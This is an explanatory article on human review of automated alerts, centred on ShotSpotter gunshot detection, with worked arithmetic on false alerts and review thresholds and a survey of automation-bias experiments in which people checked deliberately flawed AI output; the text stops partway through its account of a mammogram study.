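# Human Review of AI Alerts: When It Fails and Why Vendors' Reviewers May Be Pressured

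## How human review of automated alerts works

Many automated systems send an alert when they detect signs of a particular event, such as gunfire on a street, a gun in a camera image or a stolen card being used in a shop. These systems make mistakes, so the organizations that sell or use them often have a person review alerts before they lead to any action. The reviewer can approve, change or reject an alert. Vendors advertise human review as a safeguard, and city officials cite it when they choose a product.

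At a bank's fraud desk, software scores every card payment and flags suspicious ones, such as a television bought in Lisbon with a card that normally buys groceries in Cleveland. The flag is an alert, an automated system's report that something needs action. An employee, the reviewer, opens the payment, sees that the customer bought a plane ticket to Lisbon last week, and releases it. If the customer was in Lisbon, the flag was a false alert, which is an alert about something that did not happen. If a thief in Cleveland bought gas with a copied card and the software didn't flag it, that was a missed event. The override rate is the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject, so an employee who releases 20 of every 100 flagged payments has an override rate of 20%. Quality can't be judged from that rate alone, because the employee could be correcting poor software or releasing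 fraudulent payments.

The employee in this example never sees the payments that the software left alone, so this kind of review can remove false alerts but does nothing about most missed events. Missed events can also be easier to count than false alerts. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024) examined a trial of gunshot detection in Durham, North Carolina. Police had received alerts for 26 of the 52 known shootings in which someone was wounded or killed, and the researchers attributed eight of the misses to system failure or human error. They wrote that they could not estimate how common false alerts were. They had no comparable list of these, since a bang that was not a gunshot leaves no evidence.

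### One sound, from the microphone to the courtroom

The detector in Durham was ShotSpotter, a network of outdoor microphones made by SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter, Inc.) of Fremont, California. It had customers in 178 cities at the end of 2025, according to SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The company sent more than 328,000 gunshot alerts in 2024, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year, an annual filing with the US securities regulator.

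SoundThinking's gunshot detection system typically uses 15 to 25 sensors per square mile, mostly on rooftops and light poles. Each sensor filters out traffic and wind and reacts to impulsive sounds, which start abruptly and fade quickly. Gunshots are impulsive, but so are many other sounds. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) lists firecrackers, backfiring cars, nail guns and hammer blows among the noises that people can mistake for gunshots. Brendan Max heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and writes as a critic of the company. When a sensor detects an impulsive sound, it measures the sound's sharpness, strength, duration, rise time and decay time, and sends these measurements to the company's servers along with the time and angle of arrival.

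The servers can locate a bang only if at least three sensors pick it up. Sound travels at roughly 340 meters per second, so if the bang reaches microphone A one second before microphone B, its source is about 340 meters closer to A. All the points that fit this difference in distance lie on a curve called a hyperbola. Another pair of microphones gives another curve, and the source should lie where the curves cross. This method, called multilateration, works best over open ground. Max points out that in a city, sound bounces off buildings and takes longer paths, which distorts the arrival times. More sensors help, and SoundThinking spaces them so that six to eight on average take part in locating a bang.

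Next, software classifies the sound by comparing its features with those of known gunfire and other noises. If the software classifies a sound as obviously not gunfire, no person hears it. All other sounds go to a reviewer. Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as obvious. In the Chicago murder case against Michael Williams, which a judge later dismissed, the software had labeled a sound a firecracker with 98% confidence, but the sound still went to a reviewer, who relabeled it a gunshot.

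The reviewers work for SoundThinking at its Incident Review Center, with staff on duty around the clock in Fremont and Washington, D.C. The reviewer gets a short clip of the bang, with one second of sound before it and one second after. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2021), the reviewer looks at the waveform and listens, has only the clip to go on, and is "under significant time pressure" to call it a gunshot or dismiss it and move on to the next one. Reviewers can replay the sound, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Questions Myths and Facts*. They can also add details for officers on the way, such as signs of several shooters or a fully automatic weapon.

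A reviewer can change the machine's label from gunfire to something else, or the reverse. The most detailed press account is the Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*, which draws on an internal operations document for reviewers. ShotSpotter told the AP in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with the machine more than 90% of the time, and that it paid for the team because of the other 10%. The company did not answer when reporters later asked whether the ratio still held.

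If the reviewer confirms gunfire, an alert goes to the police dispatch center and to officers' phones and patrol-car computers, with a dot on a map, the time, the number of shots and the audio clip. San Francisco's police report an average of 34 seconds from trigger pull to alert, and SoundThinking says it typically takes 45 seconds or less. Both figures include the time needed to locate and classify the sound, so the human review itself takes less. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the company aims to finish the review step in under 60 seconds.

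For most alerts, the company's part probably ends at about this point. If a case goes further, investigators can get a summary of the incident with the approximate place, time and order of the shots. For court, SoundThinking's forensic staff prepare a longer Detailed Forensic Report on the timing and position of each shot, which the company describes as court-admissible. In a Q&A, ShotSpotter (2021) offered these reports at no extra charge and expert witnesses for a fee. By the end of 2024, the company's forensic employees had testified in more than 300 cases. The company built the system to get a patrol car moving within a minute, but it also supplies evidence for criminal trials, where the standard of proof is far higher.

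### Who does the reviewing

ShotSpotter installed its first sensors in Redwood City, California, in 1996 and left local police and 911 dispatchers to judge each possible gunshot. It added its own reviewers in 2011. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies for the company, said at a 2013 hearing that it did so because the system was known to give false positives from time to time, since "it doesn't have an ear to listen." ShotSpotter later listed its review center as one of two changes that had significantly improved its accuracy.

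Before the change in 2011, the customer's own staff, such as a police dispatcher, checked the alerts, much as a bank's fraud desk does. Afterward, the job went to the vendor's reviewers, whom the seller of the system employs or pays. A dispatcher also takes calls from residents and may know that people on the block set off fireworks every weekend. But dispatchers have many other jobs and may have little practice at telling one bang from another. A vendor's reviewer gets far more practice, listening to audio clips of such sounds all day, but may be two thousand miles from the street and is paid by a company whose income depends on keeping the police department as a customer.

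In a third arrangement, which looks less like review, judges in some American courts see a computer-generated risk score when they set bail or choose a sentence. Max counts this practice among the many uses of algorithms in criminal justice. The judge makes the whole decision and could make it without the score, so there is no alert to confirm or cancel. Still, the system is defended in the same way as a gunshot detector, on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. The same doubt also applies, because a judge may simply go along with the score instead of weighing it against the rest of the file.

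An alert can go through more than one of these arrangements. After SoundThinking's reviewer confirms a sound, a dispatcher can add notes, and officers at the scene look for shell casings. The dispatcher and officers are in some sense checking the alert, but a specialist has already confirmed the sound as gunfire, and the officers have already been sent to a shooting when they start looking.

### Before the police go out, and afterwards

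The reviewer checks the alert in that first minute, before anyone acts, so if they dismiss the sound, police don't send a patrol car. Re-analysis is a second examination of the recorded data after the first alert, often at someone's request and under quite different conditions.

Under San Francisco's procedure, gunshot sensors keep their audio for 30 hours and then delete it. Within 24 hours, police can ask the company to search the stored audio if they know of gunfire the system did not report or want to check for shots before the ones it did report. Only a small number of forensic engineers may open the recordings. To avoid listening to street audio at random, they first scan a visual display for pulses around the time in question that are strong enough to be gunshots.

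An engineer doing a re-analysis has more audio and more time than the first reviewer, and can recover a missed event, which review before action usually can't. But re-analysis happens too late to call back a patrol car. The request for it can also influence the engineer. If the police ask an engineer to find a missing gunshot at about 11:40, the engineer knows before examining the audio that they believe someone fired a gun then. The first reviewer, who hears a two-second clip without that context, has less information but is also less influenced by other people's theories.

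### What the safeguard promises, and what it needs

In the City of Sacramento's 2025 *Agreement* paper, city staff compared SoundThinking with a competitor whose system would rely on artificial intelligence alone and send its results straight to the police. They saw an advantage in having a SoundThinking employee review every activation, which makes false alerts less likely. A heading in SoundThinking's *Four Key Features of Successful Gunshot Detection Systems* makes a stronger claim, crediting the review center with confirming the accuracy of every gunfire alert. But a reviewer listening to a clip can confirm only that it sounds like gunfire. Establishing that someone fired a gun takes casings, a victim or a witness, and those turn up later if at all. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics at Montana State University, told the Associated Press that some recordings are obvious and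 others are just a ping, and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot."

The more modest promise of human review is a second judgment that can stop an error. Even that requires the reviewer to have separate evidence, time, competence, authority to stop the action, and no penalty for disagreeing. The following sections show how each of these five conditions fails.

Reviewers first need evidence besides the machine's answer, because without it they can only repeat that answer. ShotSpotter's reviewers have such evidence only in part. They hear the sound themselves, but the recording comes from the same microphones that fed the software, and they have no 911 call or camera footage to compare it with. Until June 2022 they could also see how confident the software was. Showing reviewers a confidence rating invites automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence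 against it. The company says it removed the rating so that reviewers would prioritize other elements that correlate better with accurate assessment.

Reviewers need enough time to examine the evidence. In half a minute, a reviewer can replay a two-second clip several times, which may well be enough to recognize a clear burst of shots but leaves little time to judge a single muffled pop.

Accounts of the reviewers' competence differ. Greene said in 2013 that the company liked to hire former soldiers and police officers, as well as musicians for their trained ears, and that training included hundreds of gunfire recordings and trips to rifle ranges. Max quotes job advertisements that ask for customer service skills and a year of professional experience, preferably in a call center, and cites testimony that new reviewers get two to six weeks of on-the-job mentoring. Fingerprint examiners train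 for one to two years. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fingerprint examiner prepares evidence and a reviewer decides whether to send a car, though the reviewer's label can also end up in court. Hiring and training are indirect measures of competence, and a test on sounds whose source the testers know would be a better one.

ShotSpotter's arrangement most clearly meets the condition of authority. A reviewer can dismiss a sound without anyone else's agreement, and the police then get no alert. Many reviewers elsewhere have less power. An employee who can only comment on an alert after it has gone out may not prevent anything, even if every comment is correct.

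The last condition is that reviewers can disagree with the machine without being penalized. If disagreeing means extra paperwork, a worse performance rating or an unhappy customer, reviewers will do it less, whatever they hear on the recording. Pressure can also discourage them from sending alerts. In its annual filings, SoundThinking lists both false alerts and failures to report real gunfire as risks to its reputation and growth, so its reviewers have reason to fear either mistake. Which mistake they fear more depends on which one the customer is likely to notice.

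## What a second check can add, in numbers

Suppose a gunshot detector's software sends 10,000 sounds to a reviewer, and 500 of them are gunfire. The other 9,500 are firecrackers, backfiring cars and similar noises. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the software sent every sound straight to the police, 5% of the alerts would be for actual gunfire.

A strict reviewer passes 95% of the real shots and 10% of the other noises. The police then get 475 true alerts and 950 false ones, so 33% of the alerts are true. The reviewer has blocked 8,550 false alerts but also 25 real ones. This is a large improvement, but two out of three alerts still send officers to a harmless noise, because there are 19 times as many other noises as shots and even a tenth of them outnumbers all the shots.

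A more lenient reviewer passes 99% of the shots and 20% of the noises.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Shots missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 9,500 | 5% | 0 |
| Strict reviewer | 475 | 950 | 33% | 25 |
| Lenient reviewer | 495 | 1,900 | 21% | 5 |

The lenient reviewer catches 20 more shots than the strict one but also lets through 950 more false alerts, or about 48 for each extra shot.

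The same sum is quicker with odds. Before review, the odds that a sound is gunfire are 1 to 19. The strict reviewer is 9.5 times as likely to pass a shot as a noise (95% against 10%), so the odds that a passed sound is gunfire are 9.5 to 19, or 1 to 2. For nine in ten alerts to be true, which is odds of 9 to 1, a reviewer would have to be 171 times as likely to pass a shot as a noise. A reviewer who still passed 95% of the shots could pass only about one noise in 180.

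The share of true alerts also depends on how many of the sounds the reviewer hears are gunfire. If half of the 10,000 sounds were gunfire, the same strict reviewer would send 4,750 true alerts and 500 false ones, so 90% of the alerts would be true. A high share of true alerts can therefore come from a good filter or a street with a lot of gunfire rather than from a good reviewer.

### How sure a reviewer should be

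The difference between the two reviewers may be partly one of skill, but it is also one of threshold, meaning how sure a reviewer must be before passing an alert on. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Call the cost of a false alert C_false and the cost of a missed shot C_miss, and let p be the probability that a particular sound is gunfire. Passing the sound has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it does harm only if the sound is not gunfire. Dismissing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Passing is cheaper when

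p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alert are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, so the reviewer should pass any sound that is more likely gunfire than not. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, so the reviewer should pass any sound with more than a 5% chance of being gunfire.

If a miss counts as 19 false alerts, sending all 10,000 sounds to the police does as much harm as 9,500 false alerts, and so does dismissing them all. The strict reviewer reduces that total to 1,425 (950 false alerts, plus 25 misses at 19 each), and the lenient one to 1,995. The lenient reviewer is the better choice only when a miss is more than 47.5 times as bad as a false alert. If the two mistakes count equally, the strict reviewer's total is 975, while dismissing every sound gives only 500, so a city that minded both equally would do better without the detector.

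Few people would weigh a missed shooting and a false alert equally. A missed shooting can leave someone bleeding with no ambulance on the way. A false alert wastes officers' time and sends them, expecting a gunman, toward whoever happens to be on the street. The public and its officials should decide how to weigh these errors, and a reviewer with a two-second clip is badly placed to do it for them. The company's confidential guide for reviewers, which the Associated Press obtained, lists "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind" among the factors to consider. A 100% threshold would make sense only if missed shootings did no harm. Reviewers can't be applying it literally, since many recordings leave room for doubt and the company still sent 291,726 alerts in 2021.

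The software that filters sounds before review needs a much lower threshold and should forward a lot of noise. A wrongly forwarded firecracker takes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, but no reviewer will hear a gunshot that the software discards.

### Adding another reviewer

Suppose two strict reviewers listen to each sound separately, and the police get an alert only when both pass it. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the second stops 90% of the false alerts that the first misses. Both then pass 95% × 95% of the shots, or about 451, and 10% × 10% of the noises, or 95, so about 83% of alerts are true.

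But mistakes have causes, and people who hear the same recording are exposed to the same ones. A firecracker in an alley may echo just like a pistol, and then the clip will mislead almost everyone who hears it. If the two reviewers fall for exactly the same noises, the police still get 950 false alerts and the city gains nothing from the extra reviewer. Most real pairs would fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation ρ measures the overlap, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. If each reviewer wrongly passes a share e of the noises, the share that both wrongly pass is

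e² + ρ × e × (1 − e).

With e at 10% and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 5.5%, or about 520 false alerts instead of 95. If the reviewers' misses overlap to the same degree, they pass 463 of the shots, and 47% of the alerts are true.

A less skilled check can do better if it uses different evidence. Suppose that, after the strict reviewer, the police also require support from a source that doesn't rely on the recording, and that this source supports 80% of real shots and 20% of noises. That leaves 380 true alerts and 190 false ones, so 67% are true, but it also loses many more real shots. A neighbor who saw the flash may add more than a trained reviewer, even if the neighbor is worse at telling bangs apart, because an echo in the recording doesn't affect what the neighbor saw.

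ShotSpotter's software and reviewers rely on the same microphones, and SoundThinking also adds incidents from its reviewers' work to the database it uses to train the classifier. Training on these incidents should correct many of the software's mistakes. But if reviewers regularly mistake a certain nail gun for a pistol, the software can learn the same error from their labels, and its agreement with them on the next nail gun would be very weak evidence of a gunshot.

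### Why people miss what they seldom hear

So far the example has assumed that a reviewer catches the same share of shots however rare they are, but experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among other overlapping, half-transparent objects, a little like an X-ray of a suitcase. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

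Later work has found the low-prevalence effect many times. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing it in trained radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers watching for road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites some earlier experiments in which untrained searchers missed at least 40% of targets when at most 10% of images held one. The effect matters in medicine because, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer.

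The largest differences come from an airport-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. In the underlying paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, and this relationship explained about 92% of the variation between items.

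Part of the effect is reasonable. When targets are rare, ambiguous shapes are less likely to be targets, so a searcher with a fixed threshold should dismiss more of them. That would also reduce false alarms, and Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that hits and false alarms usually both fall. But people also stop looking sooner, and some misses are hasty answers that they correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, based on a study in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

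Having two people check doesn't reliably help. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to the task, including having two searchers work together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. Two people who have both gone an hour without seeing a target are likely to get careless for the same reason, so their misses overlap.

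In the worked example, 5% of the sounds are gunfire, which is rarer than the 10% condition in the 2005 experiment. If the strict reviewer's miss rate rose by nine percentage points, as the volunteers' did between the 50% and 10% conditions, the reviewer would catch 430 shots instead of 475. The experiment's figure can't be applied directly to ShotSpotter reviewers, because the software has already cut out the clip around each bang, so they don't have to find it in a long recording. That removes much of the searching, but it doesn't prevent reviewers from getting bored or expecting the next sound to be another firecracker.

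### Did Chicago's reviewers agree with the machine?

An override rate seems to directly measure how much reviewers add. ShotSpotter's 2021 statement that its reviewers agreed with the machine more than 90% of the time implies an override rate below 10%. Max cites very different numbers from a company letter that Gary Bunyard sent to a Chicago city council committee in February 2022, covering eleven months of 2021. By Max's account, reviewers rejected 648,332 of the algorithm's gunfire classifications, or 94%, and affirmed 43,060.

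Averaging across all cities doesn't explain the gap between Chicago's numbers and the 90% agreement rate. The letter implies about 16 reviewed sounds for every alert in Chicago. If the ratio were the same everywhere, the 291,726 alerts of 2021 would correspond to about 4.7 million reviewed sounds. Chicago's 648,332 rejections are almost 14% of that, so the national agreement rate would be below 90% even if reviewers in every other city never disagreed with the machine.

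A better explanation is that the two figures measure agreement differently. In its reply to an earlier AP story, SoundThinking wrote that reviewers checked the machine's probability that a sound was gunfire, but that this number didn't determine whether they sent an alert. On its own, the classifier could only dismiss sounds. So the software might give a sound a 2% chance of being gunfire but still forward it to a reviewer, who would then dismiss it. That would count as agreement in a comparison of the two opinions, but as a rejection in a tally of everything the software forwarded. Reviewers do receive sounds that the software labeled as something other than gunfire, such as the supposed firecracker in the Michael Williams case.

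On this reading, Chicago's reviewers heard all 691,392 sounds in the letter and no others. If they agreed with the machine on at least 90% of those sounds, the machine must have labeled at least 84% of them as something other than gunfire. That is plausible for a filter that removes only the most obvious noises.

This second reading contradicts Max's description, in which all 691,392 sounds were classified as gunfire. The City of San Francisco (2021) wrote that a sound goes to the review center if its sound and visual signature match gunfire, which supports Max. SoundThinking wrote in its annual filing for 2024 that everything except obvious non-gunfire goes to reviewers, which supports the second reading. The Chicago Office of Inspector General counted 50,176 confirmed alerts from January 2020 through May 2021, or about 3,000 a month. The letter's 43,060 comes to about 3,900 a month, close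 enough to suggest that it is the number of alerts sent, including those where a reviewer overruled a non-gunfire label. This is weak evidence for the second reading. Max cites the letter as on file with him, and the company gave no counts with its 90% statement. Different denominators could explain the gap between the two figures, but nothing published shows that they do.

Max concludes that either the algorithm is highly inaccurate or the reviewers are spoiling accurate results. Another possibility is that the company deliberately set the filter to forward a lot of noise. In the worked example, the strict reviewer does good work while rejecting 86% of the sounds.

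For the same reason, neither figure measures how accurate the reviewers are. Someone who rejected 86% of the sounds at random would have the same override rate as the strict reviewer but would pass about 71 shots and 1,354 noises, a terrible result. A reviewer who always agrees with the machine has an override rate of zero and repeats all its mistakes. We can tell whether an override was right only if we know what made the sound.

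### Where the 97% comes from

SoundThinking's best-known claim is that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. *The ACLU Was Wrong About ShotSpotter® Technology*, the company's reply to the American Civil Liberties Union, says that the accuracy rate comes directly from police departments' feedback and that an outside data science firm confirmed it.

Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, describes the procedure. When a customer reports a possible error, SoundThinking opens a ticket, reviews the incident and decides whether an error occurred. It may find that it sent a false alert, that its sensors missed a shot, that the system detected a shot but sent no alert, or that the location was off by more than 25 meters. It can also conclude that the report was wrong or that the system wasn't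 meant to detect the event, for example because it happened indoors. Edgeworth recalculated the accuracy rate from the number of alerts, the reported errors and SoundThinking's conclusions. It got 97.63% for 2022 and between 97.42% and 97.82% for the three years before.

So Edgeworth checked the company's arithmetic, but not what made any of the sounds. An alert counts as correct if no customer complains about it. Officers who find nothing at the scene might not report it, because they assume the shooter left or don't have time. Max found that defense lawyers subpoenaed every reclassification notice that Chicago's police and emergency office had sent the company in 2020 and got a list of 27, while the city was receiving about 3,000 alerts a month.

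Edgeworth considered that some customers rarely report errors. In one test, it removed the customers that reported least. In another, it raised their reporting to the level of the customer at the 10th percentile and counted all the added reports as false alerts. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time. But about nine-tenths of customers report more than the one at the 10th percentile, and even the most diligent department can't report an alert as false if it never recognized that the sound was a firecracker. The tests can show only that the customers that report least don't distort the average.

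The breakdown of errors fits this explanation. In 2022, customers reported about 970 of 270,367 alerts (0.36%) as false. Errors of all kinds came to 2.37%, so roughly 85% of errors were missed, dismissed or mislocated shots. As in Durham, missed shootings are easier to notice than false alerts.

The company's "false positive rate" also differs from the usual statistical one, which is the share of non-gunfire sounds that the system reports as gunfire. In the worked example, the strict reviewer's false-positive rate is 10% by the usual definition, while 67% of the alerts are false. The company's 0.5% is the share of alerts that customers reported as false and the company accepted as false, so it includes only errors that met both conditions.

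Critics often cite the confirmed share instead, the share of alerts for which independent evidence of the event later turned up. Max writes that police found no evidence of a gun crime for 37,274 of 41,830 Chicago alerts, or 89%. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) give that figure as 45,620 of 50,176, or over 90%. Both leave 4,556 alerts with evidence. The second total includes 8,346 more alerts, all counted as having no evidence.

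SoundThinking (2024), replying to a critical New York City audit, objected that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Revolvers don't eject casings, casings can land inside a car, witnesses may refuse to talk, and most gunfire never prompts a 911 call. The letter links to recordings of unconfirmed alerts that the company says anyone can recognize as gunshots, but recordings picked by the company can't show how many of the other unconfirmed alerts were real. The objection is a good reason not to treat 89% as the share of false alerts. It applies equally to the 97% figure, which relies on taking the absence of a complaint as evidence that an alert was right. The two methods are consistent with a share of false alerts anywhere from a fraction of 1% to almost 90%.

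### A test on known sounds

To narrow that range, testers would have to make the sounds themselves. They could fire guns into bullet traps and set off firecrackers and nail guns at recorded times in neighborhoods with working sensors, then count how many shots and how many other noises led to alerts. Max describes such a test of a rival system, SECURES, in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia. Agencies independent of the developer ran it and set off fireworks to see whether the system would mistake them for gunfire. He writes that ShotSpotter's own live-fire study didn't measure false alerts, and that it took place on a quiet autumn night in open parking lots and playing fields with more microphones than usual.

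SoundThinking does test its reviewers on known sounds. According to its *ShotSpotter’s Important Role in Improving Public Safety*, trainees take over 100 hours of coursework and must correctly classify at least 90% of known impulsive sounds before they start on-the-job training. To finish, they must reach 99.96% accuracy. The 90% is measured against known answers, but the share of alerts that would be true on the job depends on the mix of sounds. In the worked example, a trainee who correctly classified exactly 90% of shots and 90% of other noises would send 450 true alerts and 950 false ones, so 32% would be true. The 99.96% would be extraordinary if it also came from known sounds that were hard to tell apart. If the company calculates it from live work, it has the same weakness as the 97%, because the company seldom learns what made the sound.

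A useful test would give separate error rates for shots and other noises, and would mix the test sounds into the normal queue without telling reviewers. Gunfire should be about as rare as on an ordinary shift, because the low-prevalence effect could make reviewers look better in an exam where half the sounds are shots. The test also needs enough sounds, because even if a reviewer passes none of 300 other noises as gunfire, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%, which would mean up to 95 false alerts in the worked example.

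The same sounds could show whether the reviewers improve on the software. Tom Chittum, a ShotSpotter vice president, told the AP that data from millions of incidents prove that they do. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice researcher, was less sure. In a 2022 study he worked on, every human listener did worse at identifying voices than a voice-recognition system alone. Morrison said he didn't know whether the result would hold for ShotSpotter. Testers could find out by scoring the software alone, the reviewers alone and the two together on the same recordings. This would also show how often the software and the reviewers make the same mistakes.

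## Why reviewers follow the machine

A reviewer and the software can make the same mistakes even when each has good evidence, because the reviewer often sees the software's answer before forming their own. Suppose a screen labels a sound "gunfire" before the reviewer presses play. The reviewer then looks for a reason to reject the label instead of working out what made the sound. The label also directs their attention. Someone who expects a gunshot listens for a sharp start and a quick fade, which a nail gun also produces, and may miss the scrape of a ladder just afterward.

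A reviewer can accept the software's label with one click. Rejecting it means replaying the clip, comparing it with sounds they remember and perhaps defending the decision to a supervisor. If the software has been right all morning, that effort seems wasted.

Some arithmetic shows why a sensible employee might stop checking. Let q be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a check would catch, L the trouble that an uncaught error causes the reviewer, and c the effort of one check. Checking is worth the reviewer's while only if

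q × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes half a minute and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error takes the reviewer ten minutes to explain. Checking then saves time only if more than one output in 16 is wrong. With an error rate of 10%, the reviewer checks everything, and two errors in every 100 outputs get through. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 5%, the reviewer stops checking and all five errors get through, so the better software produces worse results. This calculation includes only the reviewer's own time. It leaves out the much greater harm to someone whom police stop at gunpoint because of a false alert.

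Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, makes a similar argument about firms that want staff to use algorithmic hiring recommendations but stay alert enough to overrule them. The better the AI, the more reason people have to leave the decision to it. Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI may perform best together when the AI is of lower quality, depending on the people's effort, learning and skills.

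*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two explanations of automation bias, that people are saving effort and that they trust the machine too much. A reviewer who is saving effort may know that the software makes mistakes, so telling them its error rate won't help much, but making checks quicker might.

Following the machine isn't always a mistake. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the software is right about 83% of the time (0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, against 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04). A reviewer who always defers to the software will be right 95% of the time but adds nothing, while one who always trusts their own judgment lowers accuracy to 80%. To improve on the software, the reviewer has to know which of their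 own judgments are reliable and overrule it only on those. To show bias, then, an experiment has to find that people followed the machine even when they had good enough evidence to overrule it.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out (errors of omission) and followed its wrong instructions when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

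A guard watching school cameras with weapon-detection software makes an error of commission if the software labels an umbrella a rifle and the guard locks down the school without looking closely. The guard makes an error of omission if they stop watching the screens because they trust the software to raise an alert, and so miss a rifle the software didn't flag. The type of error depends on whether the software produced a wrong result or none. A gunshot reviewer who dismisses a real shot because the software labeled it a firecracker has therefore made an error of commission, even though the result is a missed event.

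ShotSpotter's reviewers never hear the sounds that the software discards, so they have little opportunity for errors of omission. The relevant experiments for them are those in which people received wrong advice.

Researchers also use the term automation complacency, which roughly means monitoring a system too little because you assume it is working. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate things. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that they overlap and share underlying processes of attention and decision-making. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably, and the distinction hardly matters for a reviewer who passes a bad alert.

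### Checking an AI's figures

One of the largest recent experiments used a dull task, which makes it a fair model of much review work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) paid 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, along with a figure for each "according to the AI" for a particular year and type of emissions, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors.

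The researchers varied three things at random. Some workers only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type the right one. Each worker's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with wrong figures.

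Having to type the right value, rather than only flag errors, made workers flag fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for workers who only flagged errors, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. In effect, the extra work made workers less willing to object. Whether that does harm depends on whether accepting a wrong figure is worse than rejecting a correct one.

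Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. The second result is surprising, because one would expect three errors in a row to make people more careful. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may have already held firm beliefs about AI, or that they judged each figure without regard to the earlier ones.

The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognize. One table suggests that this low rate was not simply deference to the AI on hard questions. The AI's figure in that table was correct, though only someone who knew the rules could tell. Workers who simply deferred to the AI would have accepted it, but just 21% did.

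Lack of knowledge explains both results better than deference does, though the experiment can't fully separate the two because every worker saw the AI's figures. It does show that a check is of little use when the reviewer isn't competent to do it. A worker who marked all seven figures as wrong would have scored 57%, not far below the actual average.

### Doctors with flawed advice

Doctors have more competence and more at stake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors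 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got recommendations without these errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That gap is an average over all six cases, only three of which included the errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the doctors lost about 28 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

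However, the comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its score. If doctors would have scored 73% without AI, the trial would have produced the same gap even if nobody had believed the wrong recommendations. To show that bad advice does harm, researchers need a third group that works without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that had this baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it. According to the article, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but this must refer to odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold.

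Medical writers still often cite an older experiment on mammograms, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

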